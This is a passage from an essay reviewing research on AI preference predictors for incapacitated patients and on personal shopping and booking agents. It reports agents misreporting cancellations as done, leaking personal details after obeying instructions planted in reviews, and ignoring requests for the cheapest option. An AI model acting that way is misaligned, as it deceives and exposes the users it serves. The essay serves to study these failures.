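The headline result was that participants agreed with the program in 65 of 75 cases (86.7%). NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, a page about a "patient co-pilot" now in development, cites this figure. But in nine of those 65 cases, the program had recommended the opposite of what the person had just chosen, and the person then accepted the recommendation. The program matched the person's prior choice in 56 of the 75 cases (74.7%).

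Even that result is less impressive than it seems. Based on the individual choices that Sim and colleagues list, giving every participant the most common answer to each scenario would have matched 53 of the 75 choices (70.7%). With all its information about each person's values and earlier decisions, the program matched only three more. The simpler method does require knowing in advance which answers are common, though it is not hard to guess that most people want resuscitation after a treatable infection and not in their last weeks.

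The workshops are more informative about why preferences carry over badly. Participants said that details of the scenario had influenced 57 of their 75 decisions. One said that "minute nuances" could change her choice from one round to the next. After a scenario about long dependence on a nursing home, she lowered both of her trade-off ratings from 5 to 1. Nine of the 15 participants revised at least one setting during the workshops. Their favourite activities stayed mostly the same, but they changed their goals of care and their views on pain and cost, which are the preferences a proxy would most need.

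The Dilemma Training study, from August 2026, had more encouraging results with 12 pairs of patients and surrogates. The system predicted 81.7% of the patients' decisions correctly, compared with 55.0% for the surrogates alone and 61.7% for the surrogates with the system's help. Recorded decisions and free-text comments made the system 15 points more accurate than ratings of the patient's values did. That makes sense, because a decision about a particular illness gives at least one example of how much discomfort a patient would put up with for another year of life, which can't be worked out from her rating comfort at 9 and a long life at 6.

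With 12 pairs, though, each pair accounts for about eight percentage points, so two or three unusual families could change the result. The surrogates also did much worse than the 68% in the 2006 review, perhaps because the dilemmas were harder or because this small group happened to guess badly. Either would widen the gap between them and the system. The scenarios were also hypothetical, and if the recorded decisions concerned dilemmas much like those in the test, the system had to generalize only a little.

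The surrogates gained surprisingly little from the help. The smallest number of decisions that fits all three percentages is 60, or five for each pair. In that case, the system got 49 right, the surrogates alone 33, and the surrogates with help 37. The system would then have been right in at least 16 cases where the surrogate had been wrong, yet the help produced a net gain of only four. Perhaps relatives who felt sure they knew the patient saw no reason to defer to the system. They may also have been unable to tell which of its predictions to trust, or may have been answering partly for themselves, since a daughter can find it hard to let her mother die, whatever the system recommends.

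Nearly everyone who proposes such systems wants the family to keep the final say, and in that case the figure that matters for the patient is 61.7%. In this small study, most of the system's advantage was lost because families resisted its answers. Some critics of the P4 worry about the opposite problem, that families will find a clear numerical answer hard to resist.

| Who or what predicted | What was predicted | Correct |
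|---|---|---|
| Surrogates in 16 studies | Patients' answers in 151 hypothetical situations | 68% |
| Program by Starke and colleagues | Answers to one question about resuscitation | Up to 70.6% |
| GPT-4, in Cheng | Choices between two treatments | 70.5% |
| Proxy in Sim and colleagues | Resuscitation in five scenarios | 74.7% |
| Most common answer to each of those scenarios | The same choices | 70.7% |
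| Dilemma Training system | Patients' decisions in hypothetical dilemmas | 81.7% |
| Surrogates in that study, alone | The same decisions | 55.0% |
| Surrogates in that study, with the system's help | The same decisions | 61.7% |

The rows cover different people and questions, so a higher figure may not reflect a better method. Only comparisons within one study are reliable.

### Predicting words and predicting wishes

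Some critics think a better score would not settle the matter. In *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable*, Sharadin argues that we shouldn't expect language models to predict medical preferences just because they are designed for prediction. Models of the atmosphere are also designed for prediction, and nobody expects them to predict what a patient wants. A language model learns to predict the next piece of a text, which is different from predicting either the atmosphere or a patient's preferences.

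Sharadin also points out that small changes in a question's wording, even in its politeness, can change a model's answer. Fine-tuning can change which wordings work, so developers might have to find and check a suitable one for every patient's model. If the P4 outputs "accept" when a question is worded bluntly and "refuse" when the same question is worded politely, it is hard to tell which answer is its prediction.

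Earp and colleagues answer that these are matters for experiment. People are sensitive to wording too. Developers could test many phrasings, combine the answers, and let hospitals use only the phrasings that had held up. This seems right, and the comparison with the atmosphere is too strong, because people's writing, unlike air pressure, can describe what they want. But averaging over wordings only makes the answer more consistent. If a patient's file contains nothing that bears on the decision, averaging the answers to twenty phrasings will give whatever the model would predict for any patient.

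Sharadin's moral argument is that a system rewarded for accurate predictions can raise its score either by learning what people want or by getting them to want things that are easier to predict. He compares the P4 to video recommendation programs, which may lead viewers towards more extreme material. He thinks the same effect in medicine would be a serious wrong.

A prediction about a patient in a coma can't influence her, and training a model once on old emails doesn't reward it for changing their author. So the argument has little force against the P4 as Earp and colleagues first described it, but more against systems that people train while they are well. In the workshops, the program contradicted participants 19 times, and in nine of those cases they came to agree with it. They may have reflected and noticed a consideration they had missed, or they may have deferred to a fluent list of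 reasons. Nothing suggests that GPT-4o's answers were aimed at making anyone predictable. But a developer who improved such a program by rewarding agreement would reward persuasion as well as accuracy.

### Unnecessary or unhelpful

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that the P4 fails whatever the patient's records contain. If the patient told her family what she would want, or wrote about it, the family and doctors should consult her words directly. Fine-tuning discards the context that helps people interpret a remark, such as when she made it, to whom, and whether she was joking. If she left nothing relevant, the model will still produce an answer that may sound like her, but it will be based on patterns from the general population, so the P4 becomes a population-based predictor that is harder to recognise as one.

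Marchegiani imagines a model that has learned that people who order Chinese food and watch horror films tend to refuse life support. The model might correctly predict that a patient who does both would refuse it, but her family would learn nothing about her values from that prediction.

Marchegiani proposes a Patient Preference Retriever in place of the P4. It would search a patient's records and show the relevant passages word for word, with their dates and sources, sorted into evidence for and against a treatment. The relatives and doctors would then decide. For the woman at 75, it would presumably find her note about comfort. If she had also written to a friend about the day her mother stopped recognising her, it might find that letter too. Her daughter could see that the letter is about losing one's family, and ask the doctors whether the treatment could cause anything like that.

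This is a good proposal, and it is plainly better than a prediction when one remark is decisive. The dilemma is less convincing when the evidence is scattered. Suppose ten remarks in the woman's messages are each 1.3 times as likely to come from someone who would refuse the treatment as from someone who would accept it. No single remark would persuade a relative. But if the remarks are independent and the odds started even, together they make refusal about 14 times as likely as acceptance (1.3 to the tenth power). A retriever would leave her daughter to weigh the ten passages herself, and people are not good at combining weak evidence.

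Marchegiani could fairly reply that remarks by one person are seldom independent, and that a model can only have learned the 1.3 from what other people said and chose. But the daughter also relies on what she knows of other people when she infers from a letter what her mother would want. Any inference from a person's words to a new decision needs some generalisation from other people, so that cannot be what makes a prediction disrespectful. The Chinese food example is objectionable because a taste for Chinese food has no bearing on anyone's reasons for refusing life support.

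The two designs may also turn out to be similar. Earp and colleagues imagine a P4 that supports its prediction by citing a 1990 email in which the patient said he would never want to live as a friend's father did after a stroke. Relatives could look for the email, and if it did not exist, they would have reason to doubt the prediction.

Other critics would put the effort into better records. Mertes argues that the advance directive is a simpler tool that would have done the job more efficiently. Sharadin would make a directive a condition of publicly subsidised care, except in emergencies. Earp and colleagues reply that campaigns for directives have had limited success over decades, and cite a review that found no evidence that planning ahead affects decisions at the end of life. They like another of their critics' suggestions, that a P4 could draft a directive for the person to correct while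 she is well. That would turn a guess into something she had approved, although, like the workshop participants, she might approve too readily.

### Right answers on the wrong grounds

Some philosophers hold that following a program that predicted patients' choices from their age and postcode would fail to respect their autonomy, even if its predictions were always correct. Sharadin compares this to sentencing an offender based on how often people of his race reoffend. In Sharadin's view, a court should consider only what actually disposes this man to reoffend, and doctors should consider only what disposes this patient to want or refuse a treatment. Earp and colleagues attribute a strong version of this view to Stephen John, in which a decision for a patient should use only the reasons and evidence she would have used herself.

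Earp and colleagues designed the P4 partly to meet this objection, since a patient's own writings at least contain her reasons. Starke and Jox, who later worked on the Swiss program, argued that this was not enough, because respecting a patient requires understanding the personal reasoning behind her preferences, and a language model cannot understand it.

Earp and colleagues answer with the example of a grandfather who wants (or does not want) treatment if he is ever in a coma with less than a 25% chance of full mental recovery. Knowing this preference helps his family even if they have no idea why he holds it. Earp and colleagues add that relatives often get such preferences wrong, even though they know the person far better than any program does, so few of them can have understood the person's reasons either.

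The example works because the grandfather's preference already covers the case, so his family can carry it out without understanding his reasons. When the decision is new, his reasons help determine what he would want. Imagine two programs that both correctly predict that the woman would refuse a ventilator, one because women her age usually refuse and the other because of her letter about her mother. They score the same on a test about ventilators. But if the choice is about a treatment that offers two good years and some forgetfulness, the first program can only extend the usual refusal to a case it may not fit. The second can use the letter to distinguish forgetting appointments from forgetting one's daughter.

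So even someone who cares only about accuracy should care about the grounds of a prediction, for the same reason that it mattered whether she chose the café for its food or its distance. The moral objection is harder to assess. If statistics are all anyone has, ignoring them does not make the decision any more the patient's own, and her doctors would then fall back on habit or their own values. Some patients might still want the statistics ignored. Earp and colleagues discuss the philosopher Mainz's point that people can have preferences about the process as well as the treatment. A woman might want her daughter to guess what she would choose, even if a program would guess correctly and her daughter would not. If she said so, that would give her family a better reason to switch the program off than any general theory of autonomy does.

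### Why nobody can fully check a prediction

Earp and colleagues give four reasons why nobody can show that a method correctly predicts what an incapacitated patient would have wanted. She may have left no record of her views on the decision. Nobody can ask her now. If doctors withhold the treatment and she dies, nobody can ask her later. If she recovers, her illness may have changed her, so that her answer differs from the one she would have given before. They stress that these problems apply to relatives and doctors as much as to programs.

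They conclude that researchers should compare methods. Competent people would answer questions about hypothetical situations, and researchers would test how well relatives, a P4 and any other method predict the answers. This comparison is fair to every method, but it relies on answers about imagined illnesses rather than decisions about real ones, a weakness Broström also found in studies of surrogates.

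The proposed test also fits poorly with what the P4 is meant to do. In reply to Schwan's criticism, Earp and colleagues say that the P4 should predict the treatment that agrees with a patient's deeper values, even where she would have chosen otherwise. It should discount a fear of needles, for example, as a surrogate should in Phillips and Wendler's case. But if someone with that fear says in the study that she would refuse an injection, a P4 that discounts the fear will score worse than one that predicts her refusal. Developers who chose the most accurate version would therefore favor one that doesn't correct for such fears.

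Researchers could instead show each person the prediction and its reasons and ask whether, on reflection, they accept it. The workshops did something like this and found 86.7% agreement, but nobody can tell how much of it came from insight and how much from persuasion. A better design might give some participants the case for the program's recommendation and others an equally fluent case against it. Agreement would be some evidence that the prediction was right if most people accepted only the recommendation that fitted their own records, but not if both groups accepted whatever they had read.

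Earp and colleagues also suggest studying people who are close to losing capacity. Researchers would make predictions from older records alone, then compare them with what the patients say shortly before they lose capacity and, where possible, after they recover. This would be closer to the real decision than any survey, because the patients would really be ill. But only some patients recover, and they may differ from those who don't. A predictor that did well for patients who were confused for a week after an operation might do much worse for the woman at 75, who won't be able to tell anyone whether it was right.

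## Do personal agents choose as their users would?

A personal agent is an AI system that takes actions such as buying or booking on one user's behalf. It makes small choices every week, and its user can see the results. While the woman is well, she can tell her agent that it has booked the wrong restaurant. Making these choices well should be easier than deciding about a treatment for someone who can't speak. But even when each choice is sensible, together they can add up to something the user would never have chosen.

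### Good guesses that make a bad series

Suppose someone picks a comedy on 60% of film nights and a drama on the other 40%, and the agent can't tell which night will be which. If it always picks a comedy, it will match the person's choice 60% of the time. If it picks at random in the person's proportions, it will match only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). A test that scores each night separately would therefore favour the agent that always picks comedies, even though it never picks a drama and the person would do so on 40% of nights.

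The gap widens with more options. Someone might choose Italian food for 30% of dinners out and each of seven other cuisines for 10%. An agent that always books an Italian restaurant matches the user's choice 30% of the time, nearly twice as often as one that copies the proportions (16%), but its user would eat only Italian food when dining out.

Whether an agent should preserve variety depends on where the variety comes from. If a traveller picks an aisle seat nine times in ten and picks a window seat the tenth time by mistake, the agent should always book the aisle. If the film watcher chooses dramas whenever his sister visits, an agent that knew about the visits could be right almost every night and also keep the mix. Accuracy and variety conflict only when the agent can't predict the variation. The film watcher may also want a drama because his last three films were comedies. A fixed ranking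 of comedies above dramas can't represent that preference, because it ignores what he has already watched.

### Popular choices and narrow ones

Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B**** Effect*, studied what happens to this variety when a language model chooses for people. They used over 110,000 choices that 1,000 American Facebook users had made about which pages to follow. For each user they made 50 pairs of pages, such as Beyoncé and Grilling Out, and asked OpenAI's GPT-4o which page the user should follow next. A generic agent had no information about the user, while a personalised agent had the user's age and gender, ten other pages they followed, and a 20-line summary of their status updates.

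Both agents picked more popular pages than a random draw from the same pairs would have. The shift was 0.21 standard deviations for the generic agent and 0.08 for the personalised one, so information about the user reduced it. But the personalised agent spread its picks less evenly across topics such as music and sport. Its topical variety was 0.31 standard deviations below the random draw, compared with 0.21 for the generic agent. Matz and colleagues also measured how much the followers of the chosen pages differed in personality. Compared with the random draw, they differed slightly less for the personalised agent's picks and slightly more for the generic agent's.

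These effects are small, and the random draw is a poor substitute for a person's own choice. The users followed both pages in every pair, so neither answer was wrong. If they had been forced to choose between Beyoncé and Grilling Out, they might also have favoured the popular or typical page. The Facebook data show the agents' tendency, but not whether their users share it.

A later experiment by the same team made a fairer comparison. Its 348 participants browsed catalogues of 150 films, 150 books and 150 podcasts and picked 10 to 15 items per catalogue, for a total of 12,097 choices. Agents running on GPT-5-mini then picked the same number of items from the same catalogues. The personalised agent worked from a 20-line summary of what the participant had written to ChatGPT.

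The generic agent's picks were much more popular than the participants' own, by 2.2 standard deviations, and somewhat more varied. The personalised agent's picks were less popular than the participants' own, by 0.74 standard deviations, which made people look more unusual than they were. Its lists covered as many genres as the participants' did, but the items in them were a little more alike, by 0.18 standard deviations. This gives only modest support to the claim that personalised agents narrow a person's range. The personalised agent's error on popularity was larger and just as unfaithful to people's tastes, since someone who likes blockbusters is badly served by a list of obscure documentaries.

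When the agents picked one item at a time instead of a whole list, they chose more popular items and a narrower range of them. An agent that picks a whole list can balance it, while one that picks a single film is in the same position as the agent that always chose comedies. Most everyday tasks call for a single choice, such as a table this Friday rather than a year of dinners. The range also narrowed when agents were given a person's actual picks from the same catalogue instead of the ChatGPT summary. Yet those agents were the only ones that did much to preserve differences between people. With the other personalised agents, participants who chose unusually varied lists were generally no more likely to receive varied ones.

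Matz and colleagues suggest letting users set how much an agent should explore. Another of their results points to a simpler remedy. They had randomly varied how the catalogues were sorted for the participants, and some people saw an order that ChatGPT had personalised for them. The order made almost no difference to how unusual or varied their picks were. An agent that sorts the options and leaves the picking to its user may therefore avoid most of the narrowing, although it also saves the user less work. (People choosing a dozen films for a study may browse more patiently than people who want to watch one tonight.)

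### Dearer recommendations for richer users

An agent that consistently favours certain options can also cost its user money. Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Et Tu, Brute?*, ran 325,000 trials with 13 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Qwen families. They invented 32 users, all called Alex. Half were wealthy and half were struggling, and they differed in work, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. The agents searched fixed lists of 200 flights, 200 health insurance plans or 200 doctoral programmes, then recommended five. Every Alex made the same requests and faced the same prices, so any consistent difference in the recommendations came from what the agent had read about Alex.

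Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to the wealthy users for every type of purchase that gave usable results. Nobody had told the models to consider wealth. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 showed the largest effect. On average, the flights it recommended to wealthy users cost $198 more than those it recommended to struggling users, and the insurance cost $284 a month more. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the differences were $92 for flights and $122 a month for insurance.

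The table shows how the difference in flight prices depended on what three of the models could read.

| What the agent could read about Alex | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full profile | $107 | $198 | $177 |
| Profile without finances | −$11 | $4 | $17 |
| Up to two of ten emails | $68 | $248 | $175 |
| All ten emails | $23 | $59 | $91 |
| Email subject lines only | $1 | −$2 | −$1 |

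Alex's wealth was easy to infer from the emails. A message about a tax return mentioned capital gains of $847,000 for the wealthy version of Alex and wages of $31,400 for the struggling version. When Gemini 2.5 Flash could open only two emails, it opened the two financial ones in 97% of trials. When the whole inbox was available, the other messages seem to have weakened the effect of the financial ones. Hiding related facts did not solve the problem and sometimes made it worse. When the researchers withheld Alex's employment, GPT-5.5's insurance gap rose from $122 to $171 a month.

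A more expensive recommendation is not always a mistake. If Alex is wealthy and says only "Find me a flight", Alex may want a comfortable seat, but may also be happy in economy. In that case, an agent that recommended a more expensive seat would have inferred the wrong preference, much like a digital twin giving the woman the answers of 75-year-old women in general. The profiles described Alex's circumstances but not how Alex had flown before, so the agents had to rely mostly on what rich and poor people tend to buy. Priyanshu and colleagues accept that they can't tell whether these recommendations would leave users worse off.

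But when Alex asked for the cheapest flight, Gemini 2.5 Flash's recommendations averaged $336 for wealthy users and $128 for struggling ones, a difference of $208, on a list where fares started at $91. The difference was $21 for GPT-5 and $20 for Claude Opus 4.8. So the model with the largest overall effect mostly did as Alex asked, while Gemini put its impression of Alex ahead of the request. The models seldom mentioned that they had passed over cheaper flights. When Alex set a price limit, such as $200 for a flight, the gap nearly disappeared for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

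Priyanshu and colleagues call this "adversarial delegation". The name fits because Gemini acted against an explicit request, but it could suggest that the agent was serving somebody else, and no seller in the experiment gained from its choices. The researchers suspect that the model read "cheapest" as cheapest among the flights Alex could comfortably afford. The remedy depends on the cause. If the agent guessed wrong about Alex's taste, more evidence, such as past bookings, could correct it. If the agent puts its own assumptions about the user ahead of the user's instructions, more evidence would not help and might even make it more confident.

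Small shifts in an agent's recommendations add up over repeated payments. Compared with agents that knew nothing about Alex, agents with personal information recommended insurance that cost wealthy users $172 a month more on average, or about $2,000 a year. Each plan might look reasonable by itself, and users can't easily notice the pattern without seeing what the agent would have recommended to a stranger.

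### Pressure from the seller's side

The lists of flights and insurance plans were neutral, but real agents buy through companies with their own interests. *SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026) tested 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 16 kinds of simulated booking, from flights to babysitters. A scripted user gave each agent standing instructions to take the cheapest option that met her requirements, stay within a budget, share only the details the service needed, and ask before sharing two particular details. Some users also wanted to approve large payments. A booking counted as a success only if the agent followed every instruction and truthfully reported what it had done.

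The success rate ranged from 2% for the weakest model to 82% for the best. A simple program with hand-written rules succeeded every time without asking one unnecessary question, so the tasks were not impossible. Liu then added one form of pressure at a time:

- Two unnecessary "recommended" fields on the booking form raised the share of cases in which agents sent a detail the service did not need from 2.4% to 58%.
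- Some reviews contained instructions telling AI assistants to pass on personal details. At least one of the requested details reached the seller in 41% of these cases, against 0.7% without such a review.
- A "sponsored" label on a dearer option raised purchases of it from 11% to 12%, and a countdown with a scarcity warning raised them to 14%.

The weak effect of the labels may not carry over to ordinary use. An agent told to buy the cheapest suitable option has a clear reason to ignore a label. If its user had asked only for "a nice hotel", a prominent "Best match for you" label might have had more influence. Liu suggests that the explicit rule may be one reason the labels had less influence than in an earlier study.

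The most common breach was sending a detail without first asking the user, although she had told the agents to. They did this in 22% of ordinary bookings, where no pressure had been added. In 97.9% of such breaches across the whole test, the service needed the detail and the scripted user would have agreed to share it. The agents would therefore have scored well on a test of predicting her answer, but they made a decision that she had asked to make herself.

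Agents that asked more questions were not more faithful. The models with the highest success rates tended to ask the fewest unnecessary questions, partly because some of the weakest kept repeating themselves. When their notes recorded that the user was undecided about a requirement and wanted to be asked, the models asked in only 46% of cases.

Liu also asked the agents to cancel subscriptions on sites that offered discounts and pauses to keep the customer. When the user had ruled out such offers in advance, no agent accepted one in 1,343 attempts. When she had said only that she wanted to cancel, agents accepted an offer or a pause in 168 of 1,343 attempts, and four of the 17 models were responsible for all 168. In 184 of the 440 attempts that ended without a cancellation, the agent told the user it had cancelled, so she would keep paying every month until she noticed the charges.

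One precise sentence therefore prevented a whole class of mistakes, as the $200 limit did for most models in the flight experiment. Precision is not always enough, because models did not reliably follow the equally explicit instruction to ask before sharing certain details. Rejecting an option may be easier for a model than stopping halfway through a task to wait for an answer. Adding a checklist of the rules raised success by at most nine points in the two models Liu tried it on. The best commercial models might do better, since Liu tested only open-weight models, with extended reasoning switched off or limited.

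### Trusting an agent one helped to build

To keep an agent from misjudging her, a user could correct its description of her before it starts work. Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, tried this with 12 people in the UK, on decisions about energy use at home. GPT-5 drafted a description of each person from a survey of their values, personality, home and finances. In interviews of about an hour, participants corrected the draft, compared the agent's answers to a few energy questions with their own, and had the description revised where the answers differed. One woman added that she would "rather be cold and have beautiful windows".

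Afterwards the participants and their agents separately answered questions about five new situations. Some agents always took the same side as their person, while at least one almost always took a different side. Because there were so few participants, Fell treats the counts as illustrations, not as estimates of how often such agents would be right.

The agents matched people best on questions where most participants agreed with each other, which is where an agent least needs to know whom it represents. They also differed from people consistently, giving more strong answers and never choosing "neither support nor oppose", although some participants did. One question was about a rule that would slow the charging of electric cars when little renewable power was available. Whenever an agent and its person took opposite sides, the agent supported the rule. The people worried about needing the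 car urgently, while the agents wrote about managing the grid. The interviews had not covered cars, so the agents relied on general principles.

Even so, 10 of the 12 participants strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well. They had not seen its answers to the new questions, and most of the answers they had seen were good from the start or improved after they corrected the description. Some preferred the agent's answer to their own, and a few changed their minds to match it, as people did in Sim and colleagues' workshops. Fell argues that taking part is an "overtrust engine", because people value what they helped to make and readily accept flattering general statements as descriptions of themselves.

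Participants were clearly more confident in their agents than the results on the new questions justified. It is less certain that building the agent caused this confidence, because Fell had no comparison group. People who received a finished agent and saw the same successful examples might have trusted it just as much. Randomly assigning some people to correct their agent and others only to read about it would help separate the two explanations. Fell points out that people may not have settled views on unfamiliar questions about energy, so some mismatches could be ordinary changes of mind. But changes of mind would not explain why all the disagreements about car charging went in the same direction. An agent managing a home could repeat that mistake every night of a windless week, and its user might not find out until she needed the car.

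### Real purchases over months and years

These studies do not test what happens when an agent spends someone's own money for a year and the person lives with the results. The participants who picked films did not have to watch them, Alex and Liu's users were invented, and Fell asked about an imagined 2035. Liu's scripted user also answered every question correctly and never tired of answering.

An agent could get better or worse at choosing for its user over time. She might complain after the third Italian dinner, and the agent would then learn something that wasn't in any summary of her messages. Or she might put up with adequate dinners because changing them is a nuisance. If the agent then treats its own bookings as evidence of her taste, its record of her meals will go from 30% Italian to 100%, even if she likes Italian food no more than before. A test of one choice at a time can't show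 which of these would happen.

Real purchases may soon provide better evidence. In *Avatar Intelligence*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe several personal agents that keep working between conversations, including Muse, which asks permission before it buys anything. They consider building a model of a user that stays consistent across tasks and over time to be an open problem. Each request for permission is a prediction about what the user wants, and her reply is a real decision. But approving a choice is easier than making one, so she might approve an Italian restaurant every Friday for a year even if she would have chosen somewhere else most weeks. A log of approvals alone would overstate how well the agent chose for her. She would also need to choose for herself in some weeks, to provide a comparison.

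## Which preferences count after the person has changed?

A personal agent that books someone's dinners every week will probably find out if her tastes change. The 75-year-old woman's doctors have only a note she wrote 15 years ago, and she may have changed her mind since. Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues (2014) point out in *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* that policies promoting advance directives rest on the assumption that patients' choices stay the same even when their health changes. If her preference did change, somebody has to decide whether the earlier or the later one should govern.

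### How often treatment preferences change

*Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviews 25 studies that recorded the goals or treatment preferences of 5,711 patients at least twice. In ten of the studies, more than half the patients changed their goals or preferences at least once. Earlier reviews had found preferences fairly stable, but they drew on studies that recorded preferences only twice, a short time apart.

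Among the 15 better studies, the share of patients who changed their answers was about seven percentage points higher for each extra round of questions. The length of the follow-up made no clear difference. This is roughly what one would expect if many patients were wavering rather than moving steadily towards a new view. Suppose a patient's underlying preference never changes, but she randomly gives a different answer one time in ten. Her answers would differ 18% of the time over two interviews and 52% of the time over seven.

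Fifteen studies are too few to settle this, and some of the changes seem to have causes. In one study, patients who had recently been in hospital were more likely to switch to wanting to die at home. In another, patients who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to switch to aggressive treatment. Murali and colleagues also mention researchers who asked terminally ill patients every 12 hours about their will to live and found that it rose and fell with their health and mood. Murali and colleagues conclude that doctors should prepare patients and families to decide when the time comes, instead of relying on old documents. But the woman can no longer take part in the decision, so her daughter still has to decide how much weight to give the note.

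*The stability of care preferences following acute illness* is closer to her case. It reports how frail older people rated the importance of six aims over 24 weeks. The rating for being comfortable stayed the same for 86% of them, but the rating for extending life stayed the same for only 61%. So the preference for comfort in the woman's note is more likely to have lasted than the one about living longer, which is the treatment's main benefit.

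When people change their preferences in opposite directions, the group's average can stay the same. In *National End-of-Life-Treatment Preferences are Stable Over Time*, Skolarus, Lin and colleagues report that older Americans surveyed nationally in 2012 and 2018 had stable preferences as a group. A program that predicts patients' choices from what similar people want might therefore stay accurate for years, even if many individuals were changing their minds.

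### How well people foresee change

The woman could have allowed for change in her note if she had expected it. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, argue that people of all ages expect to change less than they will. In their first study, 7,519 adults described their current personality. Some completed the same questionnaire as they would have ten years earlier, and the rest as they thought they would in ten years' time. The researchers compared, for example, the changes that 30-year-olds predicted with those that 40-year-olds remembered, and found that the predictions were smaller. Further studies found the same for values and for preferences such as favourite food.

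In a smaller experiment, people said they would pay $129 on average to see their current favourite band in ten years' time. Others said they would pay $80 to see their favourite band from ten years earlier play in the coming week.

Jarrett (2013) objects in *"The end of history illusion" illusion* that nobody followed these people to see how much they changed, so the 40-year-olds may have remembered more change than had happened. Quoidbach and colleagues had tried to check this with another survey, which measured 3,808 people's personalities twice, about ten years apart. On a scale where 1 means no change, the match between the two measurements was 0.52. In their own study, the match was 0.51 between present and remembered personalities, and 0.65 between present and predicted ones. This suggests that people remembered about the right amount of change but predicted too little, though the two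 surveys used different questionnaires.

Jarrett also reports the objection that someone may be sure she will become either more outgoing or less so, without knowing which, and so her best single guess is that she will stay the same. Quoidbach and colleagues partly answered this by asking 1,163 people how much they had changed or would change, and the gap remained. The evidence from concert prices is harder to defend, because people may pay less to see an old favourite band if they have heard its later albums or have already seen it five times.

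Later studies compared people's predictions with what happened to them. Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?*, used a survey in which 2,390 Americans predicted how they would rate their lives in ten years, then gave their actual rating about nine years later. About 36% had expected too little change, 38% were right, and 26% had expected too much. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020) reanalysed the survey in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think* and found that people did underestimate the size of the change on average, when rises and falls were counted alike.

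Both results are correct. In *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'*, Busseri and Harris (2020) found an average change of 0.97 points on a scale from 0 to 10, against a predicted 0.82. The difference is small, and some of it may be noise, because people's ratings vary a little from one occasion to the next for no lasting reason. This variation adds to the measured change but not to a prediction made in the same sitting as the current rating.

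When people mispredict how they will change, the direction of the error may matter more than its size. Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky (2017), in *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change*, followed 155 young adults for a year and another 203 for four months. Participants expected to improve and largely overlooked the chance of getting worse. In the first group, those whose personality scores fell had predicted an average rise of 3.6 points out of 100, but their scores fell by an average of 12.3. Looking only at people whose scores fell will make predictions seem too optimistic, but the participants as a whole also expected more improvement than they got. If people of 60 make the same mistake, they may not plan for decline at all.

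Such errors are probably not universal. In *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change*, British participants expected less change than they remembered, but Chinese participants did not. Relatives may also underestimate change in other people. In *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026), 887 Americans rated personality as changing less over a lifetime than almost anything else on a list that included health and income. But surveys of 166,971 people showed that average personality changed about as much as things like these, and often more. The woman's daughter could therefore be too confident that her mother at 75 still wants what she wanted at 60.

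Whether the earlier or the later preference should count depends partly on why the preference changed. Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change*, distinguish between changes that come from learning something about the world and changes in what a person fundamentally wants. The woman's later preference corrects a mistake in the earlier one if she came to fear the treatment less because she learned that it causes only mild forgetfulness, but not if she simply came to care less about her memory.

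### Experiences that people can't judge beforehand

Some experiences both teach people something and change what they want. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that this undermines the usual way of making a choice, which is to imagine what each outcome would be like and pick the best. Her main example is having a first child. People can't know what it will be like to love their own child until they have one, and becoming a parent changes what they care about.

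Serious memory loss may be similar. The woman knows what it was like to nurse her mother through dementia, but not what it was like for her mother to have it. Suppose she rates two more years with some memory loss at 10 points. On Paul's argument, she may have had no sound way to choose that number, and even if she did, her rating might change once she was living those years.

Critics reply that she could ask people who have had the experience. Parents can tell a person whether parenthood was worth it, even if she can't imagine it herself. If 80 out of 100 patients say they are glad they had a treatment, that is a good reason to rate it highly. A program could collect thousands of such reports and pick out those from people most like her.

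The reply is strong, but the patients' reports could mislead in two ways. Patients whose memories suffered most may be the least able to answer, which would make the treatment look better than it is. Those who do answer also judge by their current preferences. Parents usually say they are glad they had children, but they say so as people who love their children. If the treatment made patients care less about remembering things, 80 contented patients would show that people like the treated woman tend to be content, but not that the woman at 60 should have wanted to become one of them.

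Paul thinks that someone who decides purely on such evidence gives up choosing from her own point of view. She suggests that people instead ask whether they want to discover what their new life and preferences would be like. This worry matters less for a surrogate. The woman's daughter, or a program helping her, has to decide from outside the woman's point of view whether or not they use other patients' reports. But the daughter still has to decide whether the preferences the treatment would produce should count.

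### The earlier self and the later one

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit describes a young Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates in a few years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks for it, and tells her to regard the man who asks as someone else. In middle age he changes his mind and asks her to consent. Parfit suggests that she might reasonably feel that the promise still binds her, because only the young man could release her from it.

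Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give a more everyday example in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Alice has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that instruction and help her order fast food.

Alice and the nobleman both foresaw the change and said what to do about it, which gives their earlier selves about as strong a claim as an earlier self can have. That claim still has limits, because the older nobleman may have learned something about land reform and has to live without the estates, and Alice may have recovered. An assistant could reasonably remind Alice of her instruction or make her wait an hour, but refusing her a hamburger for the rest of her life would be unreasonable. The woman with the note has a weaker claim than either, because she never said what should happen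 if her outlook changed.

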